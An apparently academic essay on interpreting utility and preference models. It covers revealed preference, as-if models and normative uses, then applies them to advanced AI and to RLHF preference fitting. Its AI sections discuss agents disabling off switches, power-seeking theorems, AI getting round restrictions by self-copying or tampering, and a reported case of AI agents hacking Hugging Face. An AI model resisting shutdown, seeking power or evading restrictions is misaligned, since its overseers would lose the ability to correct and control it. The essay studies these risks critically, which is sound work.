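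Dietrich and List's own argument is flawed because it goes from accepting a theory to believing in the things the theory mentions. Chemists accept the ideal gas law without believing that molecules are points. Dietrich and List allow for this, saying that a theory can simplify a mental state just as a physical theory simplifies a volcano. But this makes their conclusion more modest. Something in the woman's mind may well play roughly the role of a preference for money, but it doesn't follow that her mind contains a complete ranking of all lotteries, or a quantity of desire that puts £40 exactly halfway between nothing and £100.

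### Preferences as patterns of choice

"The case for mindless economics", a 2008 paper by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, defends the behavioural reading. Dietrich and List find three claims in it: that choices are the only evidence that bears on an economic theory, that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent people's choices as maximising something. Economists who accept these claims can estimate how many people will buy insurance without first settling disputes in psychology.

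Against the second claim, Dietrich and List use a case from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple if he were at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. When he is offered only the medium and small apples, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his host's approval. Either motive would lead to the same choices at this table, but they are different explanations, and he could say which was right if asked.

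Another common objection is that choices depend on beliefs. Romeo drinks poison while Juliet is alive beside him, but his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with her, because he thinks she is dead. To find out what he prefers, an economist has to know what he believes, and beliefs are mental states.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this criticism shows only that economists must refer to mental states when they describe a person's options. Romeo sees his options as death and life without Juliet. His preference can still be a pattern in his choices between options described that way. The guest's choices also make sense if "taking the largest apple on the plate" is a different option from "taking a medium apple when there is a larger one".

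An economist who redescribes the options after seeing what people chose can make any choices consistent with utility maximisation. If taking an apple on Tuesday is a different option from taking one on Wednesday, no two of a guest's choices can conflict, and it is trivial to say that the guest maximises utility. So the economist needs to settle the descriptions beforehand, just as a chemist has to say which gases count as ideal before measuring their pressure.

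Philosophers still disagree about whether the behavioural reading can be defended. According to Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, most philosophers working on the subject think that decision theory can explain choices only if preferences are mental states. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, considers the objection that a pattern of choices can't explain those same choices, because "she took the £40 because that is what she takes" is circular. She answers that an explanation can bring many cases under a few patterns instead of naming causes. Expected utility theory does this. If prizes are in whole pounds from £0 to £100, 99 numbers are enough to determine a person's choice between any two lotteries. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that none of the recent defences succeeds.

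The view that preferences are mental states and the view that they are regularities in behaviour may be closer than they seem. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) argues that there is no sharp line between them, because claims about mental states defined by their roles amount to claims about how a person responds to what she encounters. Horwich made a similar point about acceptance and belief. Guala thinks preferences are dispositions, rather than mental states or regularities in behaviour. On his view, these dispositions depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different cases, just as glass and dry biscuits are brittle for different reasons.

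### Moscati on as-if models

Moscati also rejects both readings. When economists and psychologists found that people break the conditions of expected utility theory, they proposed new models. They often say that these models, unlike the old one, describe what really happens in the mind. Moscati argues that all of the new models are as-if models, so we should claim at most that people choose as they would if the model were true. Friedman defended expected utility theory in the same way, and later did the same for profit maximisation.

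In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and replace each probability with a subjective weight. Moscati illustrates this with a weight equal to the probability squared, so that an even chance counts as 0.25. If the woman who is indifferent between £40 and an even chance of £100 thinks this way, £40 has a value of 0.25 to her, not 0.5. If the values of other sums are adjusted to match, the two theories predict the same choices between any lotteries with a single prize, although they describe her mind differently.

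The two theories predict different choices when a lottery has two prizes. Suppose she has a lottery with an even chance of £40 or £100. On the old theory, £40 has a utility of 0.5 and £100 a utility of 1, so the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. She would refuse to swap it for a 70% chance of £100, which has an expected utility of 0.7. The later version of prospect theory values £40 at 0.25 and £100 at 1. It gives the £100 a weight of 0.25 and the £40 the remaining 0.75, so the lottery is worth 0.25 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.4375. A 70% chance of £100 is worth 0.7² = 0.49, so she would swap.

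Moscati doubts that anybody does such sums when choosing. People don't notice themselves doing them, and psychologists have found that many struggle with much easier arithmetic. To do the sums, the woman would also have to know that the real probability is 0.5 and that 0.25 is a distortion of it, and still use 0.25.

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) had already complained in *As-If Behavioral Economics* that such models rely on as-if arguments as much as the theory they were meant to improve on. Gigerenzer proposes instead that people follow simple rules. Under one of these, the priority heuristic, people first compare the worst outcome of each lottery. If the two differ by at least a tenth of the best outcome, they choose the lottery whose worst outcome is better. The woman choosing between £40 and an even chance of £100 compares £40 with nothing, sees a difference of more than £10, and takes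 the £40.

But the rule doesn't apply if one lottery pays at least twice as much as the other on average. She would take £40 over a 79% chance of £100, but she would prefer an 80% chance of £100 to the £40, because its average payout is £80, twice as much. So she has to work out averages before she knows whether to use the simple rule, and Moscati finds this implausible too. Under the rule, she also ignores every outcome except the best and the worst, which conflicts with experiments. He concludes that the priority heuristic is another as-if model.

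He doesn't think this is anything to be ashamed of. Even if nothing in the mind corresponds to preferences and utilities, they let economists reason about how a person's choices would change if her tastes did, and suggest ways to influence those choices. He therefore rejects the purely behavioural reading and calls his position "as-if mentalism". He also argues against Dietrich and List that nobody can believe in whatever respectable theories mention without contradiction, because expected utility theory is committed to preferences and the priority heuristic is not. He allows that a better theory of decisions may one day change this.

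Moscati's case is strong against the idea that people consciously multiply and add, but weaker against the idea that they do so unconsciously. He says that calling the calculations unconscious is only a more convoluted way of calling them as-if. But scientists test theories about how people judge distances, even though people can't introspect on that process either. The priority heuristic suggests that people look at the worst outcomes first, which researchers can check with an eye-tracking camera. The result wouldn't affect the claim of an economist who says only that people choose as if they maximised utility.

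Moscati says he is agnostic or even sceptical about the unobservable parts of these models. But he also cites experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete, go round in circles, or depend on how the researcher asks. Economists who trust those experiments can't be agnostic about whether people have a complete and consistent ranking. When they assume one, they assume something they believe is false, as does the biologist who assumes infinitely many trout.

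### Utility as a standard for choice

Philosophers often use the same mathematics to say how people should choose. In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) argues that this work is best understood as modelling too, and that a model is normative if somebody uses it for a normative purpose. He compares such a model to a caricature that makes a point about Churchill by showing him as a bulldog. A philosopher similarly represents ordinary people as ideally rational agents to say what they ought to do.

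A philosopher who assumes that preferences are transitive may mean that they ought to be, which adds a fourth meaning to the three that Musgrave found in economists' assumptions. One well-known argument for this norm is that a trader could keep taking money from anyone with circular preferences. Roussos thinks economists are confused when they defend transitivity as a norm while using it to make predictions. To predict choices, they need it to be roughly true, though it might be roughly true because people recognise the norm.

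Some assumptions in a normative model are ordinary idealisations rather than norms. Roussos counts completeness among them, because a person who can't decide between two careers needn't be irrational. He makes the same point about models of belief in which agents are certain of every logical truth. Mathematicians weren't irrational for being unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem before someone proved it. Such cases refute the claim that every feature of the model is a requirement of reason. The model therefore needs a key, in Frigg and Nguyen's sense, to specify which of its assumptions are norms and which are idealisations.

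Roussos gives an example of such a key for degrees of belief that also works for preferences. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has never compared A with C has done nothing wrong. She would be at fault only if the gaps couldn't be filled without breaking transitivity. Suppose the woman is sure that £40 is better than a 45% chance of £100 and worse than a 55% chance, but can't be more precise. Then u(40) could be anything between 0.45 and 0.55. Every value in that range ranks £40 above a 40% chance of £100, so an adviser can use the model to recommend taking the £40. The model gives no basis for recommending either £40 or a 50% chance of £100 over the other, and an adviser who insisted that u(40) was 0.5 would be treating a convenient assumption as a norm.

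### When the options or incentives change

As long as the woman faces the same choices in the same circumstances, a forecaster's interpretation of u(40) = 0.5 makes little difference. But suppose she values the certain £40 so highly because she needs £35 for the train home. Then the organisers give her a free ticket, and she now values small sums in proportion to their size, so u(40) falls to 0.4. A forecaster using the old figure would predict that she will take £40 over a 45% chance of £100, but she now prefers the gamble.

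A summary of her earlier choices gave no reason by itself to expect the same pattern, or a different one, after she got the ticket. A forecaster who asks what caused the choices has something to look for, but the mental reading doesn't identify the cause. A forecaster who took u(40) = 0.5 to measure a fixed dislike of risk would get the prediction just as wrong. Forecasters need evidence about the mechanism, which they could get by asking people why they chose the £40, or by giving tickets to a random half of them and seeing whether their choices change.

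A good fit with past choices is not enough to show that a model describes how people choose. In *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, Gamboa discusses scientists who fit models of mental processes to the behaviour of plants and bacteria, hoping to show that these organisms think. He argues that such a fit alone gives little support even to a model meant to describe a process. The same is true of people, since the two theories that agree about every lottery with a single prize fit choices among those lotteries equally well.

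Someone who reads utility as a summary can fairly reply that patterns of choice often last, and that their having lasted is evidence that they will continue. Moscati reports studies in which people's preferences between lotteries were fairly stable over time. Preferences are much less stable when something other than the date changes. People seem to be more cautious when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars, so an insurer who estimated utilities from car policies would make mistakes about houses. Adding an option to a menu can change the choice between the options already on it. In experiments that began in 1971, people would choose one lottery over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. An economist who has only a summary can rely on it for the kinds of change under which the pattern has already held.

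Sen's example of the guest shows what a causal explanation can add. Politeness to his host would explain the guest's choices at the table, and so would a rule that he follows in any house but his own. If the host leaves the room, he will take the largest apple if he was being polite to her, but not if he was following the rule. Somebody who knows which explanation is right can predict what he will do alone, even though he has never been in this situation before.

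Normative models raise a similar problem. Lukas Beck and Marcel Jahn proposed in 2021 that philosophers can trust such a model in new cases if it matches their considered judgements in familiar ones. Roussos objects that they give no reason to expect the match to continue. Scientists who extend a model to new cases usually think it has captured a stable cause, but he finds no similar argument in Beck and Jahn's account. He would examine the model's idealisations and its purpose. For example, a financial adviser whose model gives sensible results for £100 bets would have to check whether it leaves out anything that matters more when a client could lose her home before using it to advise on a mortgage.

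## Modelling advanced AI as a utility maximiser

People who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous often model a very capable system as an expected-utility maximiser, and infer that it would try to acquire resources and would stop people from switching it off. A financial adviser who uses the same mathematics can check her model against choices her clients have already made, which isn't possible for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

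Suppose a company has an AI agent that books flights for its staff and values nothing except finishing the job. Somebody might turn it off first, so it has a 99% chance of finishing if it leaves its off switch alone and a 99.9% chance if it disables the switch. If finishing is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, disabling the switch has an expected utility of 0.999, against 0.99 for leaving it, so a maximiser disables it. An agent with a different job would also disable its switch, since it couldn't do that job once it was off. Both agents would also take extra money or computing power if that raised their chances at all. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful.

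Now suppose the agent also dislikes interfering with its operators, and counts disabling the switch as a loss of 0.05. Disabling the switch is then worth only 0.949, so the agent leaves it alone, even though it still maximises utility. The conclusion that an agent will resist shutdown therefore needs a premise about what the agent values, as well as the premise that it maximises utility.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) sets out a well-known argument by Joe Carlsmith that relies on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and their power will grow until humanity has lost control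 altogether, which will be a catastrophe. If power helps with almost any goal, that would explain why so many agents would seek it and why it is hard to find a useful goal that is safe.

### The exploitation argument

The usual reason for expecting a capable system to maximise utility is that others could exploit it if it didn't. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A. A trader offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, charging 1 each time. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it would get. It ends up with A again, having paid 3, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

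Circular preferences like these break transitivity, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If breaking any of the conditions exposed an agent to a guaranteed loss, and capable agents avoided such losses, then capable agents would meet all four. The theorem implies that they would then choose as if they maximised expected utility, whatever their internal workings. Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, that competition may favour agents that choose this way even if nobody designed them to.

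Adam Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that this reasoning fails. He disputes the claims that breaking any of the conditions makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that people could make useful predictions from knowing that an AI maximises utility.

For each of three of the conditions, philosophers have found trades that exploit agents who break it, but they have found none for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, another to avoid a 1% chance, another to avoid a 0.1% chance, and so on without end. This looks odd, but the agent gets a little safety for each penny, so it isn't certain to lose. An AI might choose this way if it thought that the suffering of infinitely many people would be infinitely bad. Bales thinks that modellers could drop continuity, or keep it as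 long as they remember that it is a simplification. Continuity would then have the same status as the infinite population in the Hardy–Weinberg model.

He also doubts that capable systems will always avoid exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards seem to survive this, presumably because hardly anybody can exploit it. A trader would have to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer. Somebody could also take advantage of an AI by lying to it or threatening it, which would work just as well on an agent with consistent preferences.

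Consistency also has drawbacks. Effort that goes into making an AI's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about the stock market. If the AI describes the world in fine detail, calculating the expected utility of every option takes more computation than any machine could manage. And an AI with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, may not want to build a consistent successor, because the successor would have to lack one of those preferences. The successor might, for example, be willing to pay to swap C for A, which its creator would regard as paying to be worse off.

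The objection about prediction is the most serious. An observer can describe any behaviour as utility maximisation by distinguishing options finely enough, as an economist does when treating an apple on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday as different options. The agent that lost 3 to the trader might have wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and paid a fair price each time. To learn anything from the claim that an AI maximises utility, we have to restrict what its utilities could be. That requires knowing something about its goals, which the exploitation argument seemed to make unnecessary.

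Bales still accepts a weaker argument, that the risk of exploitation probably pushes AI systems towards behaving more like maximisers than they otherwise would, especially in situations that arise often or where people could exploit them. Researchers might learn about the likely goals of future systems by studying current training methods. He also recommends using several models at once, including game theory and looser ideas of what pursuing a goal means, because he expects every model of an unprecedented technology to leave out something important.

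### How a weak chess player predicts a strong one

In an online discussion of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a reader defended the maximiser model as a useful tool for some observers. A poor chess player may have no better way to predict a stronger opponent than to expect high-scoring moves. The opponent may be following rules of thumb and making mistakes, but the weaker player can't predict those mistakes. She can still predict with some confidence that she will lose, even though she doesn't know his next move.

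This is a good reason to accept the model without believing it, but it depends on the observer as much as on the agent. A grandmaster watching the same game might know that the stronger player always brings his queen out too early, and could predict him better with a model that includes this fault. If people are in the weak player's position with a future AI, they may have to use the maximiser model because they have nothing better.

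The reader admitted that the defence is slightly circular, because whether a move is good depends on how it is scored. In chess, everybody knows that the aim is to win. But suppose the strong player is a father who is letting his daughter win. She will predict his moves badly if she expects good ones, though he may be very skilful at losing without her noticing. Similarly, somebody who applies the model to an AI has to know the AI's goal before they can predict what it will do. Without knowing the goal, they can conclude that the AI will probably achieve it, but not that the AI is seeking resources.

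### Goals, beliefs and an alternative to the maximiser

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having goals and beliefs and acting sensibly on them. Levine thinks this is an increasingly useful way to predict AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not from a person. An investigator can adopt the stance as a policy without deciding whether the agents really have goals, just as Cohen's attorney adopts the premise that her client is innocent.

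The stance requires attributing beliefs as well as goals, and an observer may be unable to separate the two. Suppose a delivery drone sets a pizza down on a busy road. It may be trying to deliver the pizza but have a map that wrongly marks the road as the customer's address, or it may have a correct map and be trying to cause an accident. Levine notes that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, so nobody can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

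If the observer already knows the goal, she can do much better. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose well across many changes to their surroundings. In one simple case, an agent chooses between treatment X, which works only on patients with a hidden condition, and treatment Y, which works only on patients without it. The observer varies the proportion of patients who have the condition, and finds that the agent switches from Y to X when it passes one third. At that point the two treatments must look equally good to the agent, so it must believe X is twice as effective as Y. For example, it might expect X to cure 80% of suitable patients and Y 40%. This inference assumes that the agent only wants to cure people. If it also wants to save money, and X is expensive, she has misread its beliefs.

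Levine also describes another model of an agent, the "active predictor" from theoretical neuroscience, whose goal is a set of probabilities for what it will observe. If the goal gives an observation the probability g, the surprise of that observation is −ln g. The agent adds up the surprise it expects from each plan, subtracts the information it expects to gain, and chooses a plan with a low total. An animal whose goal gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C will find cold surprising, so it will look for shelter.

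Suppose an animal is an active predictor whose goal gives warmth a probability of 0.7 and cold 0.3. If it stays in its burrow, it will certainly be warm and will learn nothing, so its score is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. Outside, warm and cold weather are equally likely, so the average surprise is 0.78. Finding out which it is subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, leaving a score of 0.09. The animal goes out because that score is lower. An expected-utility maximiser with utilities of ln 0.7 for warmth and ln 0.3 for cold would stay in, unless it could use the information later. If the goal gave warmth a probability of 0.9, the active predictor would stay in too, because the scores would be 0.11 inside and 0.51 outside.

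The two models agree if the value of information is left out, so this alternative doesn't remove the worry about AI systems that seek resources. It does show that the worry depends heavily on the agent's goal, since an agent that wanted only to observe what it already predicted would look for a dark, quiet room and have little use for power. The predictor model is also meant for agents with limited computing power, and lets them use simplified beliefs. An exact maximiser has to update its beliefs perfectly and compare an enormous number of possible futures.

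### Theorems about seeking power

If gaining power helped achieve almost any goal, people could predict that an AI would seek power even if they didn't know its goal. Several researchers have tried to prove something like this.

Suppose a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves three other outcomes open. Suppose also that the reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the chance of a tie is zero, so the system must keep running to reach the best outcome three times in four. If running left 99 outcomes open, it would be the better choice 99% of the time.

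Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), prove results of this kind without assuming any particular distribution. They start with an arbitrary list of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the outcomes. With the rewards 9, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The 9 falls on shutdown in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the system does better to keep running. They prove that if one choice opens up a copy of all the futures that another does, and possibly more, then at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other. (The theorem has some further conditions, such as that the agent can't reach the same futures by another route.)

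They define power, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from its current position, averaged over the rewards it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single outcome after shutdown is worth 0.5 on average. The best of the three outcomes still possible if the system keeps running is worth 0.75 on average, so running gives it more power.

In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a shutdown state or go into one of two rooms, which together have three places where it can stay. They prove that if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, at least half of the arrangements of rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raise this to at least three quarters, the same figure as in the simple case. They add that perhaps only one reward function in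 a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015, which Thorstad explains. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent adds up how much it values the state of each one. Suppose the agent can take more resources out of a region than it has to put in. If it doesn't care about that region and can use the extra resources elsewhere, every best strategy involves taking them. If it does care, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

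Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by spoiling a 1, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each region by the number of 1s there, multiplied by a weight. Suppose the region where people live has ten 1s with a weight of 1, and another region has ten 0s with a weight of 3. If the agent spoils all ten of the people's bits and spends the energy on the other region, it loses 10 and gains 30. Thorstad points out that the designers could give the people's region a large weight. If that weight were 5, the agent would bring resources into the region instead of taking them out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly answered this objection by arguing that the agent still wouldn't leave the region alone. It would turn as many bits as it could into 1s, which is unlikely to be what the people there want, because human preferences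 are complicated.

### From the theorems to trained systems

These theorems are about the best choices for an agent with given rewards in a given environment. They don't cover which rewards developers will choose, what goals a system will learn from them, or how close it will come to choosing optimally. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced systems trained by reward would tend to seek power for most settings of the reward. Levine notes that systems trained to maximise a reward often don't seek that reward once they are in use.

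The figure of three quarters also depends on giving every outcome the same distribution of rewards. Suppose the designers favour shutdown a little, so that its reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, while the others still range from 0 to 1. Half the time, the reward for shutdown is above 1, so it is the highest. The rest of the time, it has a one-in-four chance of being the highest. Shutdown is therefore best in 62.5% of cases. The theorem about rearrangements is still true, but it does not describe how these designers choose rewards.

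Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about values in general. It considers a man who values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks an AI that has learned its values from reasonably good training would be in much the same position.

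Someone who worries about AI could reply that this is what is in dispute, because choosing safe goals and getting a system to learn them may be very hard. That is fair, but the evidence for it has to come from studying how training works, not from counting rearrangements. Thorstad discusses cases where training went wrong, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests, but he thinks the systems involved are too simple to tell us much. He asked GPT-4o, a language model that he says is far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But what a model says in a conversation is weak evidence about what it will do as an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so regardless of what they might have said about hacking.

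Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how to count outcomes. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. In the simple case, replacing the one shutdown state with six Dreamland states would put the best outcome in Dreamland six times in nine. If the theorem's defenders accept this, people can make AI systems safe by offering them a Dreamland. If they reply that a clever system would see that the six states are much the same, they can't infer anything about shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. They could perhaps argue that the outcomes open to a running system differ in ways that matter to it, while those in Dreamland don't, but that again requires knowing something about its goals.

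Thorstad also argues that the theorems are about a different claim from the one Carlsmith's argument needs. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want power so much that they accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Turner and colleagues define "power" as just being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use that kind of power to save the whales.

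Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and that keep its present desires intact. According to Thorstad, he also finds a bias towards keeping options open. To see how a bias against chance can arise, suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and values each of the four at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best about 29% of the time, rather than a third, because the average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value is. This bias is small, and Gallow doesn't think that such biases amount to a drive for power. Getting rid of people might even close off options, since there would be fewer agents left to interact with.

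A reader objected that over a series of choices, most random desires would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident of this. One difficulty is that an agent that settles on a complete plan at the start may choose differently from one that decides afresh at each step. The simple case with four outcomes supports the reader's objection when gaining control requires no sacrifice and lets the agent reach outcomes it otherwise couldn't. If the early steps require sacrifices or are risky, whether the agent would favour gaining control depends on how much it wants those outcomes.

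Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much with predictions, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A fortune might be more useful than an army to one agent and less useful to another. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The simple case suggests why. If "keep running" left all four outcomes open, including shutdown, it could never be the worse choice, whatever the rewards. An agent could still decline absolute power if it objected to the means of getting it, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks.

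### What a model of extinction would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would have to contain before anybody could use it to assess an argument that AI would cause human extinction. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, but they don't take a position on whether it is true.

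The argument they examine has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take the world apart for resources. Third, if it does so in the extreme, people die, because they depend on their bodies and environment. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI would get round any restrictions people put on it.

They compare the problem to checking whether a rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves. A crude model may be good enough for this, but not if the moon in it stands still. In the same way, they think that a model for assessing the extinction argument must meet five conditions:

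1. Its builders must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Chess would fail this condition as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms.
2. The things people care about, such as happiness and being alive, must not be basic elements of the model. One in which the AI has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
3. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
4. Some of the outcomes must represent human extinction.
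5. There must be some way for the AI to get round restrictions. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions because they are part of its environment, or use something its designers didn't know about.

They add that anyone who wants proofs needs experts to be able to find strategies close to the best possible and show that they are. The real world meets the other conditions but not this one.

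The simple case with four outcomes fails most of these conditions. Its outcomes are labels with rewards attached, and the system has no restrictions to get round. The universe of bits represents dismantling things better, but it contains no people, only a region where they are supposed to live. At most, these models can help assess the step about taking resources. Kovarik and colleagues worry that any model that met all their conditions would be too complicated to solve, and that experiments with very powerful AI could cause the disaster they were meant to study. Existing scientific methods might then be unable to detect the risk even if it were real. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest that researchers may be able to split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model.

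The conclusions of an economic model can depend heavily on what the modeller leaves out. A model might describe an economy where people and an AI own and trade goods, but nobody produces anything new. If the AI can also kill everyone and take their goods without losing any of its own, and it always prefers having more, it will do so. This result is almost built into the assumptions, since the people in the model are no use to the AI except as owners of things it could take.

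The AI's best choice can change if people also produce things. Suppose they own tools and goods worth 50 to the AI, and trading with them is worth 10 to it every year. If it kills them, it gets the 50 at once but can earn only 4 a year by running their tools itself. After t years it has gained 50 + 4t by killing them or 10t by trading, so trading is better if it plans more than about eight years ahead. Economists have long held that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at making everything, but that argument assumes neither side can take the other's tools. If the AI learned to earn 10 a year or more with the tools, it would always gain more by killing people. The AI in this model doesn't care about people, so it would spare them only because they were useful.

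### Which conclusions need the literal reading

Some claims about risk need an AI that really does maximise expected utility, while others need much less:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Money, time and computing power would help with most goals an AI might have. | Nothing about how the AI chooses |
| An AI will usually beat people at something it is trying to do. | It is more capable than they are at that task, and they know what it is trying to do |
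| An AI may interfere with its off switch during a long task. | It is persistent and able to work round obstacles, and doesn't object strongly enough to interfering |
| An AI will disable its off switch for any gain, however small. | It maximises exactly, and nothing it values counts against interfering |
| Almost any error in an AI's goals would lead to extinction. | It pursues its goals to the extreme, and the other steps that Kovarik and colleagues list are also true |

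The flight-booking agent shows the difference between the two claims about the off switch. Disabling the switch gained it only 0.9 percentage points, so it would do this reliably only if it noticed tiny advantages and cared about nothing else. A cruder agent might not notice the switch. But if three of its attempts to book a flight had failed because somebody turned it off, it might well try to do something about the switch, even if its preferences were inconsistent in other ways.

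The objections to the exploitation argument therefore do not show that an advanced AI agent would be safe. An agent that a trader can repeatedly exploit could still be very good at breaking into computers, just as a company whose board has circular preferences can still pollute a river. Showing that such an agent is either safe or dangerous requires evidence about its goals and abilities.

An engineer who designs an off switch can also use the maximiser model as a severe test. If the switch would work even against an agent that took every opportunity to disable it, it should work against a less determined one with the same abilities. She can use the model this way without believing that any real system is a maximiser. Someone estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction can't, because the estimate depends on how closely real systems resemble the model.

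## Simplified models of preferences in AI training and testing

Researchers can test how closely a real AI system resembles a utility maximiser by giving it many choices and checking whether a utility function fits its answers. AI companies already fit similar models to people's choices to train chatbots.

### What raters' choices measure

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people known as raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company fits a score for each response to these choices, then trains its chatbot to give responses that score highly. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that a rater chooses response A over response B at

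1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is one half. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the gap that fits best is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. Response A names a tablet, and response B adds a warning that the tablet is dangerous for people on a common heart medicine. In one group of 100 raters, everybody is nearly indifferent, and 60 choose A. In another group, 60 healthy raters mildly prefer A, while 40 who take the heart medicine strongly prefer B. The fitted gap is 0.41 in A's favor for both groups, so a chatbot trained on either group's choices would learn to leave out the warning. But if a mild preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 10, the second group is better off with B by (40 × 10 − 60 × 1)/100, or 3.4 per rater.

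Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose response A over response B. A company can use the Bradley–Terry model to predict that about 60% of similar people would choose A, without believing the model literally. Taken literally, the model says that every response has a single value on a scale all the raters share, and that raters perceive this value imperfectly, so A is slightly better than B and the 40 raters who chose B were wrong. The prediction is enough for a company that wants to know whether users will choose its new chatbot's answers over the old one's, but it doesn't support a claim that the new chatbot is safer, because the scores don't measure how much harm the outvoted raters would suffer.

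The company could learn more by showing the same raters the same pair again. Nearly indifferent raters would often change their minds, while the divided group would mostly choose as before. Even this wouldn't reveal how much the 40 care.

### Hidden differences among raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. Its example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2. But 80% of users choose the response that leaves out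 the grants, so that response scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the chatbot stops mentioning them.

With more than two responses, the scores can even conflict with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, the average share of raters who choose a response over each of the others. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 20%, and B wins 70% because everybody prefers it to C. B therefore gets the highest score, and the fitted scores imply that about 58% of raters would choose B over A, although only 40% do. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, since the 60 could put A on top by claiming to prefer C to B.

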